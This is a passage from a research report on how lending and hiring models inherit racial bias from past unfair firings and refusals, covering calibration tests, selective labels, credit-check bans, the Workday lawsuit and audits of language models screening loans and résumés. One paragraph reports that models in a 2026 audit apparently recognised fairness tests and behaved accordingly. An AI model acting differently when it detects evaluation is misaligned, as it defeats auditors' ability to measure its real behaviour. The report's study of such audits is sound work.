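The audit is seriously limited because its profit test covers only people who got loans. A lender could refuse Black applicants at random, offer fair prices to the rest and still pass, so the platform's approvals could be discriminatory without its profits showing it. The audit's estimates of race are also imperfect, which usually makes racial gaps look smaller than they are. The audit covers only one lender, although Coots and colleagues point out that studies of consumer and business credit scores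 have found errors in the same direction.

### How an underestimate can still pass on injustice

The credit models in these audits favour Black borrowers in one sense, when their predictions are compared with the defaults that actually happened. But past discrimination may have caused some of those defaults.

In the postcode example, the race-blind model gave Black applicants an average predicted risk of about 7.5%. Their actual default rate was 8.0%, and under fair employers it would have been 6.5%. The model therefore underestimated their actual risk by half a percentage point, but its prediction was still a full point higher than their risk would have been under fair employers. As a group, Black applicants still bore two-thirds of the increase in risk that unfair firings caused. White applicants bore the remaining third, because the model overestimated their risk by half a point.

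An auditor with perfect data on race and repayment could make only the first comparison. The second requires knowing how many people would have defaulted in a fairer labour market, which no loan file records. Calibration tests in general can show that a model's predictions don't match its records, but a model that exactly reproduces the historical bias in those records will pass.

A score that overestimates how well a group will repay on average can still underestimate the group's most reliable members. Bakker and colleagues found that Black people had lower scores than white people even when both groups later repaid equally well. Among people who had no serious delinquency from 2016 to 2020, the average score at the start of that period was 735 for white people and 660 for Black people. A Black borrower who never misses a payment may therefore pay more for a loan because their file resembles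 those of people who defaulted.

### Who gains when the predictions improve?

In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster and colleagues tested an argument lenders often make, that better models will help people whom older scores misjudge. They compared machine learning with simpler statistical methods for US mortgages. According to the summary in Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), *Credit Scores*, predictions became more accurate for every group, but Black and white Hispanic borrowers became worse off relative to white and Asian borrowers.

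A more accurate model can reduce a group's approvals. Suppose an old model gives 100 Black applicants the same predicted risk of default, 10%. A new model correctly separates them into 40 people at 4% and 60 people at 14%. The average is still 10%, but a lender with a cut-off of 11% would have approved all 100 under the old model and approves only 40 under the new one. If the new model splits white applicants the other way, with more of them moving down than up, the racial gap in approvals will grow. Fuster and colleagues attribute the unequal gains to the machine-learning model's greater flexibility.

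Albanesi and Vamossy got a more encouraging result when they compared a widely used credit score with their own machine-learning model of default on consumer debts. Their model assessed minority borrowers more accurately and improved their credit standing, because it handled poor data better. The evidence on race is weaker than the evidence on age or income, though, because they inferred race from census data and combined Black and Hispanic people into one group, which could hide a loss for one of them. VantageScore's study showed how much a rough measure of race can conceal.

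The results may differ mainly because the studies start from different baselines. A new model can easily improve on a credit score that handles thin files badly. It is less likely to help when the old model already used the main facts about a borrower and the new one only adds finer distinctions. Blattner and Nelson's machine-learning models left the gap in accuracy between groups almost unchanged, which suggests a further limit on what a new model can improve.

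In its case against Earnest, the student lender that settled in 2025, Massachusetts objected to the lender's use of the default rate at an applicant's college. This rate can improve a lender's predictions, but like a postcode, it describes other people. A graduate who has never missed a payment gets a worse score if earlier students at the same college defaulted, whatever the reason. Poor teaching may be the cause, but a college with mostly Black students could teach well and still have a high default rate because its former students had little family wealth or employers would not keep them on.

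A calibration test might not detect this. If graduates of that college do default more often, including the college's rate could make the predictions more accurate, and removing it could make the model understate their risk. The settlement left open whether a court would have accepted accuracy as a defence.

### Loan officers and algorithms

A race-blind model might still be fairer than the person it replaces. Bakker and colleagues caution that their results do not rule out discrimination by lenders, and they cite many studies that found racial gaps in lending, especially where loan officers have discretion. The gaps seem to persist even when software removes some of that discretion. Blattner and Nelson cite Bartlett and colleagues (2019), who found that loan terms still differed between groups at online lenders with automated underwriting.

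*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2023 lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants for conventional home-purchase loans and 5.8% of white applicants. It cites an analysis of confidential data from 2018 to 2021 in which a gap remained after adjustment for credit score, income, debts, loan size and the value of the home. In the same data, lenders were more likely to give "Other" as the reason for refusing applicants of colour than for refusing comparable white applicants.

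Studies like these compare applicants who look alike on paper. Bartlett and colleagues do the same, as do Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), who examine both human and algorithmic mortgage decisions. Coots and colleagues point out two weaknesses of this approach. A researcher who lacks some of the lender's information may mistake a difference in risk for discrimination, or miss real discrimination. And if the researcher has all the information that a race-blind algorithm used, the comparison will never find discrimination, because applicants with identical features get identical decisions. In the postcode example, an analyst who adjusted for postcode would have found no racial gap in refusals.

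Credit scores may also be miscalibrated by race. If Black borrowers default more often than white borrowers with the same score, a gap in refusals that remains after adjusting for the score might partly reflect risk that the score missed. It might also reflect loan officers' prejudice, and we can't separate the two using refusal rates alone.

### Language models as loan officers

Some lenders have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in parts of the mortgage process. A lender could ask one to read an application and recommend a decision. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tests what would happen if lenders let a language model decide by itself, though it acknowledges that they don't normally do this.

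Agarwal and colleagues describe an early experiment by Bowen and colleagues (2024), who based 6,000 test applications on 1,000 real mortgage records and varied the stated race and credit score. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo treated applicants measurably differently by race. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* reports the same for several open models. On average, minority applicants were approved less often or got worse terms than other applicants with identical finances, and the differences were larger than those in historical lending data.

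Real applications seldom state race so plainly to whoever judges them, so Agarwal and colleagues varied the neighbourhood instead. They took 8,373 mortgage applications that lenders had refused, all from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. Each model judged every application twice, once with the original neighbourhood and once with a mostly white one in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. The prompt included the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents, and everything about the applicant stayed the same.

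Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions with a white neighbourhood. The fourth model, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions, but when it refused both versions, it tended to list more reasons for the one from the minority neighbourhood, which gives the applicant more to fix before trying again.

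Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help, as the gaps shrank in some cases and grew in others. Agarwal and colleagues tried three instructions. One was to make unbiased decisions and obey fair-lending law, another was to ignore the neighbourhood, and the third stated that a decision influenced by neighbourhood demographics would be illegal.

These were small models, mostly from 2024, and larger, newer ones did better on a different test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. They put 40 names that suggest a race and gender on each of 12 invented credit files and asked the models to rate the applicants, approve or refuse them, and rank them in groups of four. No racial difference was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. If anything,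 the ratings very slightly favoured Black applicants.

The models might have behaved well because they recognised a test. When they ranked files that differed only in the name, they gave everyone the same rank. Asked later about the purpose of the request, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised rankings, in which the applicants also differed in quality. The models described only 2% of those as fairness tests, and the rankings still showed no significant racial difference. However, there were too few credit files for the lending rankings to rule out a small penalty.

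The two tests don't contradict each other. Newer models may have stopped reacting to race in general, or they may have stopped reacting only to names, which researchers have used in such tests for decades. Testing the newer models on Agarwal and colleagues' neighbourhood data would help show which.

A language model that has not been trained on a lender's files has not learned from the lender's record of defaults. If its recommendations change with an applicant's name or neighbourhood, the cause must be the text and feedback used to train it. But a lender that uses the model will probably give it the applicant's credit score, savings and time in the current job. Tests that hold these constant can't detect the effect of an unfair firing that has already lowered all three. Even if the model's recommendations don't depend on names, it will still recommend refusing the person whose finances the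 firing damaged.

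## What do hiring models learn from records of who was hired and fired?

An unfair firing can count against a worker in the next job application. Many employers use software to sort applicants, and some of it learns from records of earlier applicants and employees. Lenders have a fairly clear label to train on, whether the borrower repaid, but employers have no equally clear record of who was a good worker, so they have to choose a substitute.

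### Four labels for a good worker

| Label | What the model learns to predict | How unfair treatment gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Past hiring decisions | Whom recruiters chose | Recruiters passed over able Black applicants |
| Manager ratings | What supervisors thought | Supervisors judged or monitored workers unequally |
| Length of stay | Who remained longest | Unfair firings and hostile supervisors cut some stays short |
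| Dismissal | Whom the employer fired | Firings without cause count as failures by the worker |

Past hiring decisions are the easiest label to collect, and a model trained on them learns to imitate recruiters. The harm this does depends on the recruiters. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies. On average, employers contacted applicants with distinctively white names about 2.1 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names, but the discrimination was heavily concentrated in certain companies. They identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants, using a method that should wrongly include no more than about one in twenty of the companies it lists. A model trained on decisions from one of those companies would probably learn far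 more bias than one trained on a typical firm's.

The best-known failure of this kind is a recruiting tool that Amazon built and later abandoned. According to the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the company trained it on ten years of résumés from a mostly male workforce, and the tool learned to favour men's résumés and penalise women's. This case concerned sex and past hiring rather than race and firing.

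A company can also train a model to look for people who resemble its current staff. Current staff are the people it hired and has not fired, so both hiring and firing decisions shape the label. Suppose a company hires 100 equally able workers of each race, and each year it unfairly fires 8% of the remaining Black workers and 2% of the remaining white workers. After five years, 66 of the Black workers and 90 of the white workers are still there. The fired workers are missing from the examples of good workers rather than labeled as bad ones, so anyone checking the training data for unfair firings would find none.

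Unlike a manager's rating, length of stay doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but an employer who judges hires by it will still count a worker who left after three months to escape a racist supervisor as a poor hire. As with a loan default, the label is accurate if the employer only wants to predict a cost, in this case the cost of replacing staff, but biased if the employer treats a short stay as a sign of poor work.

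Dismissal has the most direct link to unfair firing. In the earlier invented example, Black workers were dismissed at twice the rate of equally good white workers.

### How a firing counts against the worker again

Applicants seldom write on a résumé that they were fired. But the résumé may show a job that lasted four months, followed by a gap, and a model can use both as features. Either can be a warning sign, since some people are fired for poor work. However, a past firing can raise a worker's predicted risk even when it had nothing to do with their ability.

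Take 1,000 Black and 1,000 white workers, none of whom deserves to be fired. In every job they hold, employers unfairly fire 8% of the Black workers and 2% of the white workers, at random within each group. A race-blind model then learns to predict who will be fired from the next job:

- **Workers with a past firing.** There are 80 Black workers and 20 white workers in this group. Employers will fire 8% of the 80 and 2% of the 20, or 6.8 people out of 100, so the predicted risk is 6.8%.
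- **Workers without one.** There are 920 Black workers and 980 white workers. Employers will fire about 93 of these 1,900 people, so the predicted risk is 4.9%.

The model learns that a past firing raises the risk of another by nearly two-fifths, although it makes no difference within each race. The past firing is a proxy for race, like the postcode in the lender's model. The model also harms the 20 white workers who were fired unfairly, because it predicts a risk more than three times their real risk of 2%.

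The employment gap after a job loss can add to the penalty, because Black workers tend to take longer to find new work. If 25% of unemployed white workers and 14% of unemployed Black workers find a job each month, 18% of the white workers and 40% of the Black workers will still be looking after six months. A model that marks applicants down for gaps that long will penalise Black workers at more than twice the rate of white workers, even if everyone lost their jobs for the same reason. Some employers also check applicants' credit reports, which will show any missed payments.

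The worker could hide the firing by leaving the short job off the résumé, but that would lengthen the gap and remove a line of experience. There is direct evidence that missing experience hurts applicants.

### When early discrimination becomes a lack of experience

Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025), in *Systemic Discrimination*, measured how discrimination in a first round of hiring affects a second. They distinguish three kinds:

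- **Direct discrimination** occurs when a decision-maker treats people from two groups differently although everything else on their applications is the same.
- **Total discrimination** is the average difference in treatment between people from two groups who had the same qualifications at a chosen starting point.
- **Systemic discrimination** is the part of the total that would remain if the decision-maker applied one rule to both groups. It comes from discrimination in other decisions, which changed what the applications contain.

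The total is the sum of the other two. Whether a difference in treatment counts as discrimination depends on the researcher's starting point. At the second application, a person with experience and a person without it are not equally qualified, so a researcher who starts there wouldn't count the difference in their treatment as discrimination. A researcher who starts before the first job could.

In an October 2024 draft, Bohren and colleagues describe sending fictitious résumés to car-industry employers. They varied whether the name was distinctively Black or white, and whether the applicant had one earlier entry-level job in the same industry and area. About 1,000 applications produced these callback rates:

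| Applicant | White name | Black name | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One earlier job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

Employers discriminated much more against beginners than against experienced applicants, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Beginners need a callback to gain the experience that would shrink the gap. To estimate how callbacks turn into experience, Bohren and colleagues surveyed 107 hiring managers in the industry, who said that about 55% of callbacks lead to an offer for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it. The researchers also counted local openings and found a median of eight.

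A rough calculation with these figures shows how the gap carries over. Suppose everyone applies for eight jobs in the first round and each application succeeds or fails independently. Each application gives a white beginner a 14% chance of an offer (0.256 × 0.55) and a Black beginner a 7% chance. By the end of the round, 70% of the white beginners and 45% of the Black beginners have found a job. Everyone then applies for eight more jobs in the second round.

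| Rule in the second round | Chance of a job, white | Chance of a job, Black | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers treat each group as they do now | 82% | 62% | 20 points |
| Employers treat everyone as they now treat white applicants | 82% | 78% | 4 points |
| Employers treat everyone as they now treat Black applicants | 71% | 62% | 9 points |

The last two rows contain no direct discrimination, so their gaps are entirely systemic. Each gap equals the 25-point difference in experience times the benefit of having experience. That benefit is larger under the rule applied to Black applicants, because employers are so reluctant to call back Black beginners. A race-blind model trained on these employers' decisions would give experience a single value, probably between those two benefits. It would still pass on a gap, even though it treated no one differently by race.

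Bohren and colleagues report that systemic discrimination made up nearly half of total discrimination where the number of job openings was at the median, which is close to the 9 points out of 20 in the last row. In the middle row the share is only a fifth, so its size depends partly on which neutral rule an employer would adopt. The share is smaller where there are very few jobs, because hardly anyone gets experience, and where there are very many, because nearly everyone does.

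The size of the gap isn't typical of American employers, because the researchers chose car-industry firms, where Kline and colleagues had found the largest racial gap in callbacks. They also compared only applicants with a job and applicants without one, so the experiment doesn't show how employers or models react to a short job or a gap in employment. It does show that one employer's prejudice can become a difference in qualifications that a later employer weighs neutrally.

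Bohren and colleagues call discrimination *informational* when unfair treatment makes a worker look less able than they are, and *technological* when it makes them less able. Both are forms of systemic discrimination. An unfair firing can cause both, since it leaves a suspicious gap on the résumé and the worker misses months of training. An employer who knows about the unfairness can allow for the misleading résumé, but the worker still lacks the skills they would have gained from the training.

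### Do people discount a tainted record?

In a December 2023 draft, Bohren and colleagues report experiments that cast doubt on whether human recruiters would recognize and allow for the damage discrimination had done to a person's record. If recruiters did, employers could avoid much of the problem by keeping people in charge of hiring.

In one experiment, researchers asked hiring managers to rate résumés for entry-level jobs. Some résumés with Black names listed the work experience that Black applicants would have gained without discrimination. Others listed less, in line with a field study by Pager (2003), which found that employers advanced fewer Black applicants than equally qualified white ones. The researchers told the managers about that study and explained how its findings accounted for the differences in experience. The managers rated résumés with Black and white names about equally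 when the experience was the same. But they still gave lower ratings to résumés that listed less experience because of past discrimination, and the total racial gap in ratings was about 20% of a standard deviation.

A laboratory experiment more closely resembled the problem with managers' ratings. Some participants rated workers' performance using a signal that the researchers had skewed up or down according to a randomly assigned group. A second set of participants predicted performance from those ratings alone. All participants knew about the skew and were paid for accurate predictions. The first set corrected part of the error, but the second made no statistically significant correction for the rest. A company that trains a model on ratings is in a similar position to the second set, except that it usually doesn't know which way the ratings are skewed.

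The wording of an assessment can matter as much as a score. In the second experiment of the 2024 draft, 296 hiring managers rated invented applicants for science and engineering jobs who each had a recommendation letter. A language model wrote the letters from identical résumés but described men and women differently. The managers rated women with letters written for women 28.6% of a standard deviation lower on likelihood of hiring than men with letters written for men. When the women had the men's letters, with only the names and pronouns changed, the gap was small and statistically insignificant. This experiment concerned sex, but supervisors' written reviews of Black and white employees could carry bias in the same way.

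### Language models that screen résumés

Employers can now ask a general-purpose language model to assess applicants without training it on their own records. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 such models on about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs. For each advertisement, they created four pairs of applicants who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They gave the models one applicant at a time, and each model answered yes or no on whether to offer that applicant a phone interview.

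The only model from 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white names. It gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it chose only the white applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Kline and colleagues found about the same average gap among human employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results could be chance given how many models the researchers tested. The other four, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no clear gap.

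Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to train models to behave well first overcorrected the bias and then brought the models closer to neutrality. This is plausible, but the claim about 2023 is based on one model. Many of the later models are small or cheap versions, and the researchers switched off reasoning in some of them.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), by contrast, found that models gave non-white candidates lower scores when the job advertisement used coded language that hints at who is unwelcome. It tested six models that anyone can download, including versions of Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek. The effect was 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every comparison went the same way. When the models played job-seekers, the same language reduced the non-white characters' interest in applying.

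The two audits gave the models different clues about race. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, an explicit demographic label was the main cause of the gaps, but real applications rarely include one. Gao and colleagues used only names, many from lists that researchers have used since 2004, so developers may have trained their models not to react to them. A model's bias can also depend on both the clue and the task. Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more than any other model did in Gao and colleagues' test, but in the mortgage experiment by Agarwal and colleagues it refused far more applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York than identical ones from white neighbourhoods. Fair treatment of names is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat a postcode or a historically Black college.

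Gao and colleagues also gave both applicants in each pair the same job history. This is the right way to isolate the effect of a name, but it meant they could not test whether a model penalises the short jobs and gaps that unfair firings leave in a person's work record. A model that treats every name equally could still reject most people with such a record.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A US lawsuit against Workday, which sells personnel software, could reveal more about what hiring tools learn. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights reports that one rejection came within an hour, and another was for a job he was already doing as a contractor at the same company. The plaintiffs argue that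 Morehouse College on his résumé could have indicated his race, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026).

Mobley claims that Workday's algorithms "are only trained on incumbent employees", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). If so, they would learn from people whom each employer had hired and not fired. He also alleges that one tool detects when an employer disfavours members of a protected group and then recommends that group's members less often. Workday disputes the training claim, and told the court that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI. Another disputed tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills on a résumé with those in the job advertisement, which doesn't require any record of who was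 fired.

The court has not decided whether any of the tools discriminates. In July 2024 it dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims continue, and it held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. The court contrasted Workday's tools with a spreadsheet (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't responsible, because its product took no part in the decision. Workday's tools allegedly do take part, by recommending some applicants and rejecting others.

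The age claims have advanced furthest so far. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide collective action, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes that would also cover race, sex and disability. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also asked the court to break up the age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

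Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. It also says the plaintiffs' statements describe the same rejections and silence from nearly 500 employers that had not turned on a disputed feature as from 112 that had. If that is right, a long run of rejections is weaker evidence that the software is biased. But people who join a lawsuit about rejection will mostly report rejections, so the comparison can't show whether the tools changed anyone's chances.

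Better evidence exists but is hard to obtain. Strydom reports that in 2026 the court declined to order Workday to produce records of the people who had applied to its customers, because the employers own those records and Workday can't freely open the accounts that hold them. The court also ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests of Candidate Skills Match confidential, because its lawyers had used them to give legal advice. An outside researcher auditing a model trained on personnel files would face similar obstacles, and would also need to know which past firings were justified.

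None of these audits and rulings covers a deployed model trained on dismissals or turnover. Evolv sold a tool that predicted which workers would quit, but Barocas and Selbst describe only a feature the company dropped and don't report how the tool scored Black applicants. The claim that hiring models learn from unfair firings is therefore supported by a plausible mechanism and evidence about its separate parts, but not by a documented case. For lending, there are audits of real models and real defaults.

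## How do past refusals distort the next training set?

A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only by making the loan, and an employer finds out how well an applicant works only by hiring them. Their records therefore contain no outcomes for the people they turned away, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. This year's decisions thus determine whose outcomes can be used to train the next model.

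### How a wrong belief survives retraining

Suppose a large employer in one neighbourhood fires many of its Black workers without cause, and 12% of borrowers there default that year. The next year the risk falls back to 6%. But the lender's model, trained on the bad year, still predicts 12%, and the lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 10%. When it retrains the model, it has thousands of new loans from other places but none from this one, so it has no new data to correct the old estimate.

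A lender that underestimates a group's risk soon finds out because it loses money. If the model predicts a 6% default rate where the true rate is 12%, the lender makes 1,000 loans, expects 60 defaults and gets 120. The next model will correct the error. If the lender overestimates the group's risk instead, it may never find out.

Some of the missing outcomes exist elsewhere. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that are hidden from those that never occur. An applicant refused by one bank may borrow from another, and a credit bureau will have the record. Blattner and Nelson relied on such records when they looked at mortgage applicants' other debts. If every lender refuses an applicant, there is no repayment to record.

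Selective labels also affect audits. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a credit model only on approved applicants systematically misstates its accuracy and fairness for the whole applicant pool. An auditor can still compare approval rates, since every applicant gets a decision. But to check whether a lender approves the same share of reliable payers in each group, the auditor would need to know which refused applicants would have paid.

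### Estimating the missing outcomes

Lenders often try to fill the gap with *reject inference*, which means estimating how the refused applicants would have repaid. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists reweighing and extrapolation among the methods. Suppose 100 people applied with similar files, the lender approved 20, and three of those defaulted. With reweighing, the lender counts each of the 20 borrowers five times, as if it had made 100 loans and seen 15 defaults. With extrapolation, if defaults rise steadily as credit scores fall towards the cut-off, the lender assumes that they keep rising below it.

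Reweighing works only if the refused applicants resemble accepted ones with similar files. If a loan officer picked the 20 because they made a good impression in person, the other 80 are probably riskier and 15 defaults is too low an estimate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. For example, a lender that refused everyone of a certain kind has nobody to count five times. The paper proposes filling some of the gaps with cases on which experts consistently agree, but if loan officers share a prejudice, their agreement would put that prejudice into the data.

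A lender with several loan officers can also use the lenient officers' loans to estimate how some of the strict officers' refusals would have turned out. An applicant whom a strict officer refuses might have got the loan from a lenient one, so if applicants reach officers more or less at random, the lenient officers' loans will include people similar to those the strict officers refused. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea. The method can't help with applicants whom every officer would refuse, or at a lender where one model makes all the decisions.

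### When past prejudice makes a model more favourable

Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that a model trained on a prejudiced lender's loans can favor the group the lender was prejudiced against.

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants have identical files. A loan officer interviews them and can tell who is safe, middling or risky, but doesn't record these ratings. The officer accepts white applicants who are safe or middling, but only Black applicants who are safe.

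| Invented example | Applicants in each group | Default risk | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 400 | 2% | Accepts | Accepts |
| Middling | 400 | 10% | Accepts | Refuses |
| Risky | 200 | 16% | Refuses | Refuses |

If the lender had accepted everyone, 8% of each group would have defaulted. Instead, its records contain 48 defaults among 800 white borrowers, or 6%, and 8 defaults among 400 Black borrowers, or 2%. A model trained on these records with race as an input will predict a default risk three times as high for a white applicant as for a Black applicant with the same file. If the lender refused applicants with a predicted risk above 5%, it would accept every Black applicant and refuse every white one.

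Rambachan and Roth call this *bias reversal*. It occurs only when the lender sees outcomes just for accepted applicants, the officer holds one group to a stricter standard, and the officer uses information that isn't in the file. Without that extra information, the officer's prejudice doesn't produce the reversal. If the officer had accepted the same types from both groups but rejected half of the qualifying Black applicants by tossing a coin, the records would show a 6% default rate for both groups.

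Rambachan and Roth's main result assumes that the model sees race, but proxies can have a similar effect. Suppose that, as in the earlier postcode example, 80% of the Black applicants and 20% of the white ones live in Eastside. The recorded default rate is then 3.3% in Eastside and 5.6% in Westside, so a race-blind model would favour Eastside. Eastside's advantage depends on which Black applicants the officer refuses. If the middling ones mostly live in Westside, their absence from the records makes Westside look safer, which mainly helps white applicants.

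### When the prejudice persists

The same officer's decisions can also produce a model that is prejudiced against Black applicants, if the lender chooses a different label.

| What the model learns to predict | White applicants | Black applicants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, from accepted applicants only | 6% | 2% | Prejudice reverses |
| The officer's refusal, from all applicants | 20% | 60% | Prejudice persists |
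| Default, counting every refusal as a default | 24.8% | 60.8% | Prejudice persists |

When the lender trains only on accepted applicants, the officer's prejudice affects who is in the data, but every recorded outcome is true. The other two labels cover all applicants, but the prejudice distorts the labels. Models trained on an employer's past hiring decisions are therefore likely to reproduce its recruiters' prejudice.

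Rambachan and Roth tested their theory on records of more than 350,000 police searches in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They deleted some searches to simulate police with different degrees of bias against Black people, and hid the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. Greater police bias led the model to rate fewer Black people as high-risk when it predicted whether a search would find contraband, but more when it predicted whom the police would search. But Rambachan and Roth simulated the form of bias their theory assumes, so the exercise can't show how often real records work this way.

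The reversal probably doesn't provide reliable protection. In the loan example, the lender accepts all 1,000 Black applicants because it expects 2% of them to default, but 8% do. If it retrains the model on those loans, the predicted risk for Black applicants rises to 8%. The predicted risk for white applicants stays at 6% because the lender made no new loans to them. The model then rates Black applicants as riskier, although the two groups are equally likely to default.

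Audits of real lending have also found that Black borrowers default more often than white borrowers with the same score, which is the opposite of what reversal alone would produce. Some loan officers may still select in this way, but other differences between the groups seem to outweigh the effect.

Rambachan and Roth assume that the records measure the outcome correctly, which isn't true when employers fire people without cause. If a company hires only outstanding Black applicants and then fires some of them unfairly, the hiring makes its Black employees look better in the records and the firing makes them look worse. The company couldn't tell from its personnel files which error is larger.

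### From a missed payment back to the job market

Refusals by employers and lenders can also reinforce each other. A missed payment after a job loss damages the worker's credit report, which the next employer may read before deciding whether to hire them. Employers usually see the list of debts and late payments, not the credit score. In *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021) report that about 60% of employers in a 2010 survey checked the credit of at least some applicants. They also cite a survey of low- and middle-income households with credit card debt, in which one in ten unemployed respondents said they had lost a job offer or been turned down for a job because of their credit report.

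In Corbae and Glover's model in *Employer Credit Checks* (2024), productive workers are less likely to default, so firms create more jobs for people with good credit. An unemployed worker with poor credit struggles to find a job but can't repair their credit without one, which Corbae and Glover describe as a poverty trap. Someone who defaulted only because of an unfair firing would face the same trap.

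### What happened when states banned the checks

Washington State restricted employers' use of credit reports in 2007, and ten more states had followed by the time of Friedberg and colleagues' study. The laws exempt many jobs, especially in finance, but they seem to have helped people with money problems. Among unemployed people who had recently been unable to meet essential expenses, Friedberg and colleagues found that the bans raised the rate of finding jobs by about 28%, equivalent to finding work roughly seven weeks sooner. Those who found jobs also kept them longer.

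*No More Credit Score*, by Ballance, Clifford and Shoag, found a similar benefit by comparing neighbourhoods. Employment rose by roughly 4% to 7% among residents of areas with average credit scores below 620, but fell, relative to other places, in areas averaging between 630 and 650. Overall employment hardly changed, which suggests that the bans mostly affected who got hired.

Black workers may have been among those hurt by the bans. Ballance and colleagues estimate that a ban raised the chance of unemployment for Black adults of prime working age by one percentage point relative to white adults. Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, found that bans lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 points and raised involuntary separations among newly hired Black workers by 4 points. The laws may therefore have added to the job losses that damage credit. Friedberg and colleagues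 could not check these results because their survey included too few Black job-seekers in the states with bans.

### Why a ban could hurt the people it was meant to help

Employers who can't see credit reports look for other evidence. Ballance and colleagues examined 74 million online job advertisements and found that, after a ban on employer credit checks, more jobs in areas with low credit scores required a degree or previous experience. Those requirements can exclude Black applicants whom earlier discrimination kept out of a first job.

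Employers may also fall back on assumptions about race, even though that is illegal. Suppose an employer believes that 80% of white applicants and 60% of Black applicants suit a job, and hires anyone who seems at least 70% likely to be suitable. It also believes that 75% of suitable applicants have clean credit reports, compared with 25% of unsuitable ones.

| Invented example | White applicants hired | Black applicants hired |
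|---|---|---|
| With credit checks | 65 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Without credit checks | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

When credit checks are allowed, the employer hires applicants with clean reports, because their chance of being suitable is above 70% in both groups. If the checks are banned, it judges everyone by its belief about their group. As a result, 55 Black applicants who would have been hired are rejected, even though Black applicants had worse credit on average. The ban also doesn't help any Black applicant whose credit suffered because of an unfair firing.

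Bartik and Nelson emphasise a different reason, which is that employers learn less about Black applicants from interviews and other screening tools. They estimate that the random error in these signals is about 60% larger for Black job-seekers than for white ones. A credit report can then help a Black applicant by making up for an uninformative interview. This would also explain the extra separations, since employers that choose less accurately will hire more people who don't suit the job.

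Other evidence suggests that credit reports matter less to employers than these results imply. *Bad Credit, No Problem?* (Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2020) compares people whose bankruptcy had just been removed from their credit report with people still waiting, since US credit bureaus remove one type of bankruptcy after seven years and another after ten. Within three years, credit card limits rose by $1,328, or nearly half. Employment hardly changed, and the data ruled out a gain of more than 0.4 percentage points. The effects were also small for minority workers.

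Dobbie and colleagues attribute the contrast to what a past bankruptcy predicts. People whose bankruptcy had recently dropped off their credit reports were still more likely to miss card payments than others with similar credit scores. But they were about as likely as similar workers to be in the same job three years later. An employer would therefore lose little by ignoring an old bankruptcy.

The same researchers found no effect on employment from the state bans either. Friedberg and colleagues repeated that part of the analysis and got the same result, but point out that yearly data may miss people finding work a few weeks sooner. Bankruptcies may also be the wrong credit problem to study. In a 2012 survey, depending on the type of job, 31% to 61% of employers named debts in collection as the most important item on a credit report, and only 3% to 17% named bankruptcies. Unpaid bills in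 collection are the most common serious delinquency among Black 30-year-olds, so the loop between jobs and credit is probably stronger for them than the bankruptcy results suggest.

### When a loan makes the borrower worse off

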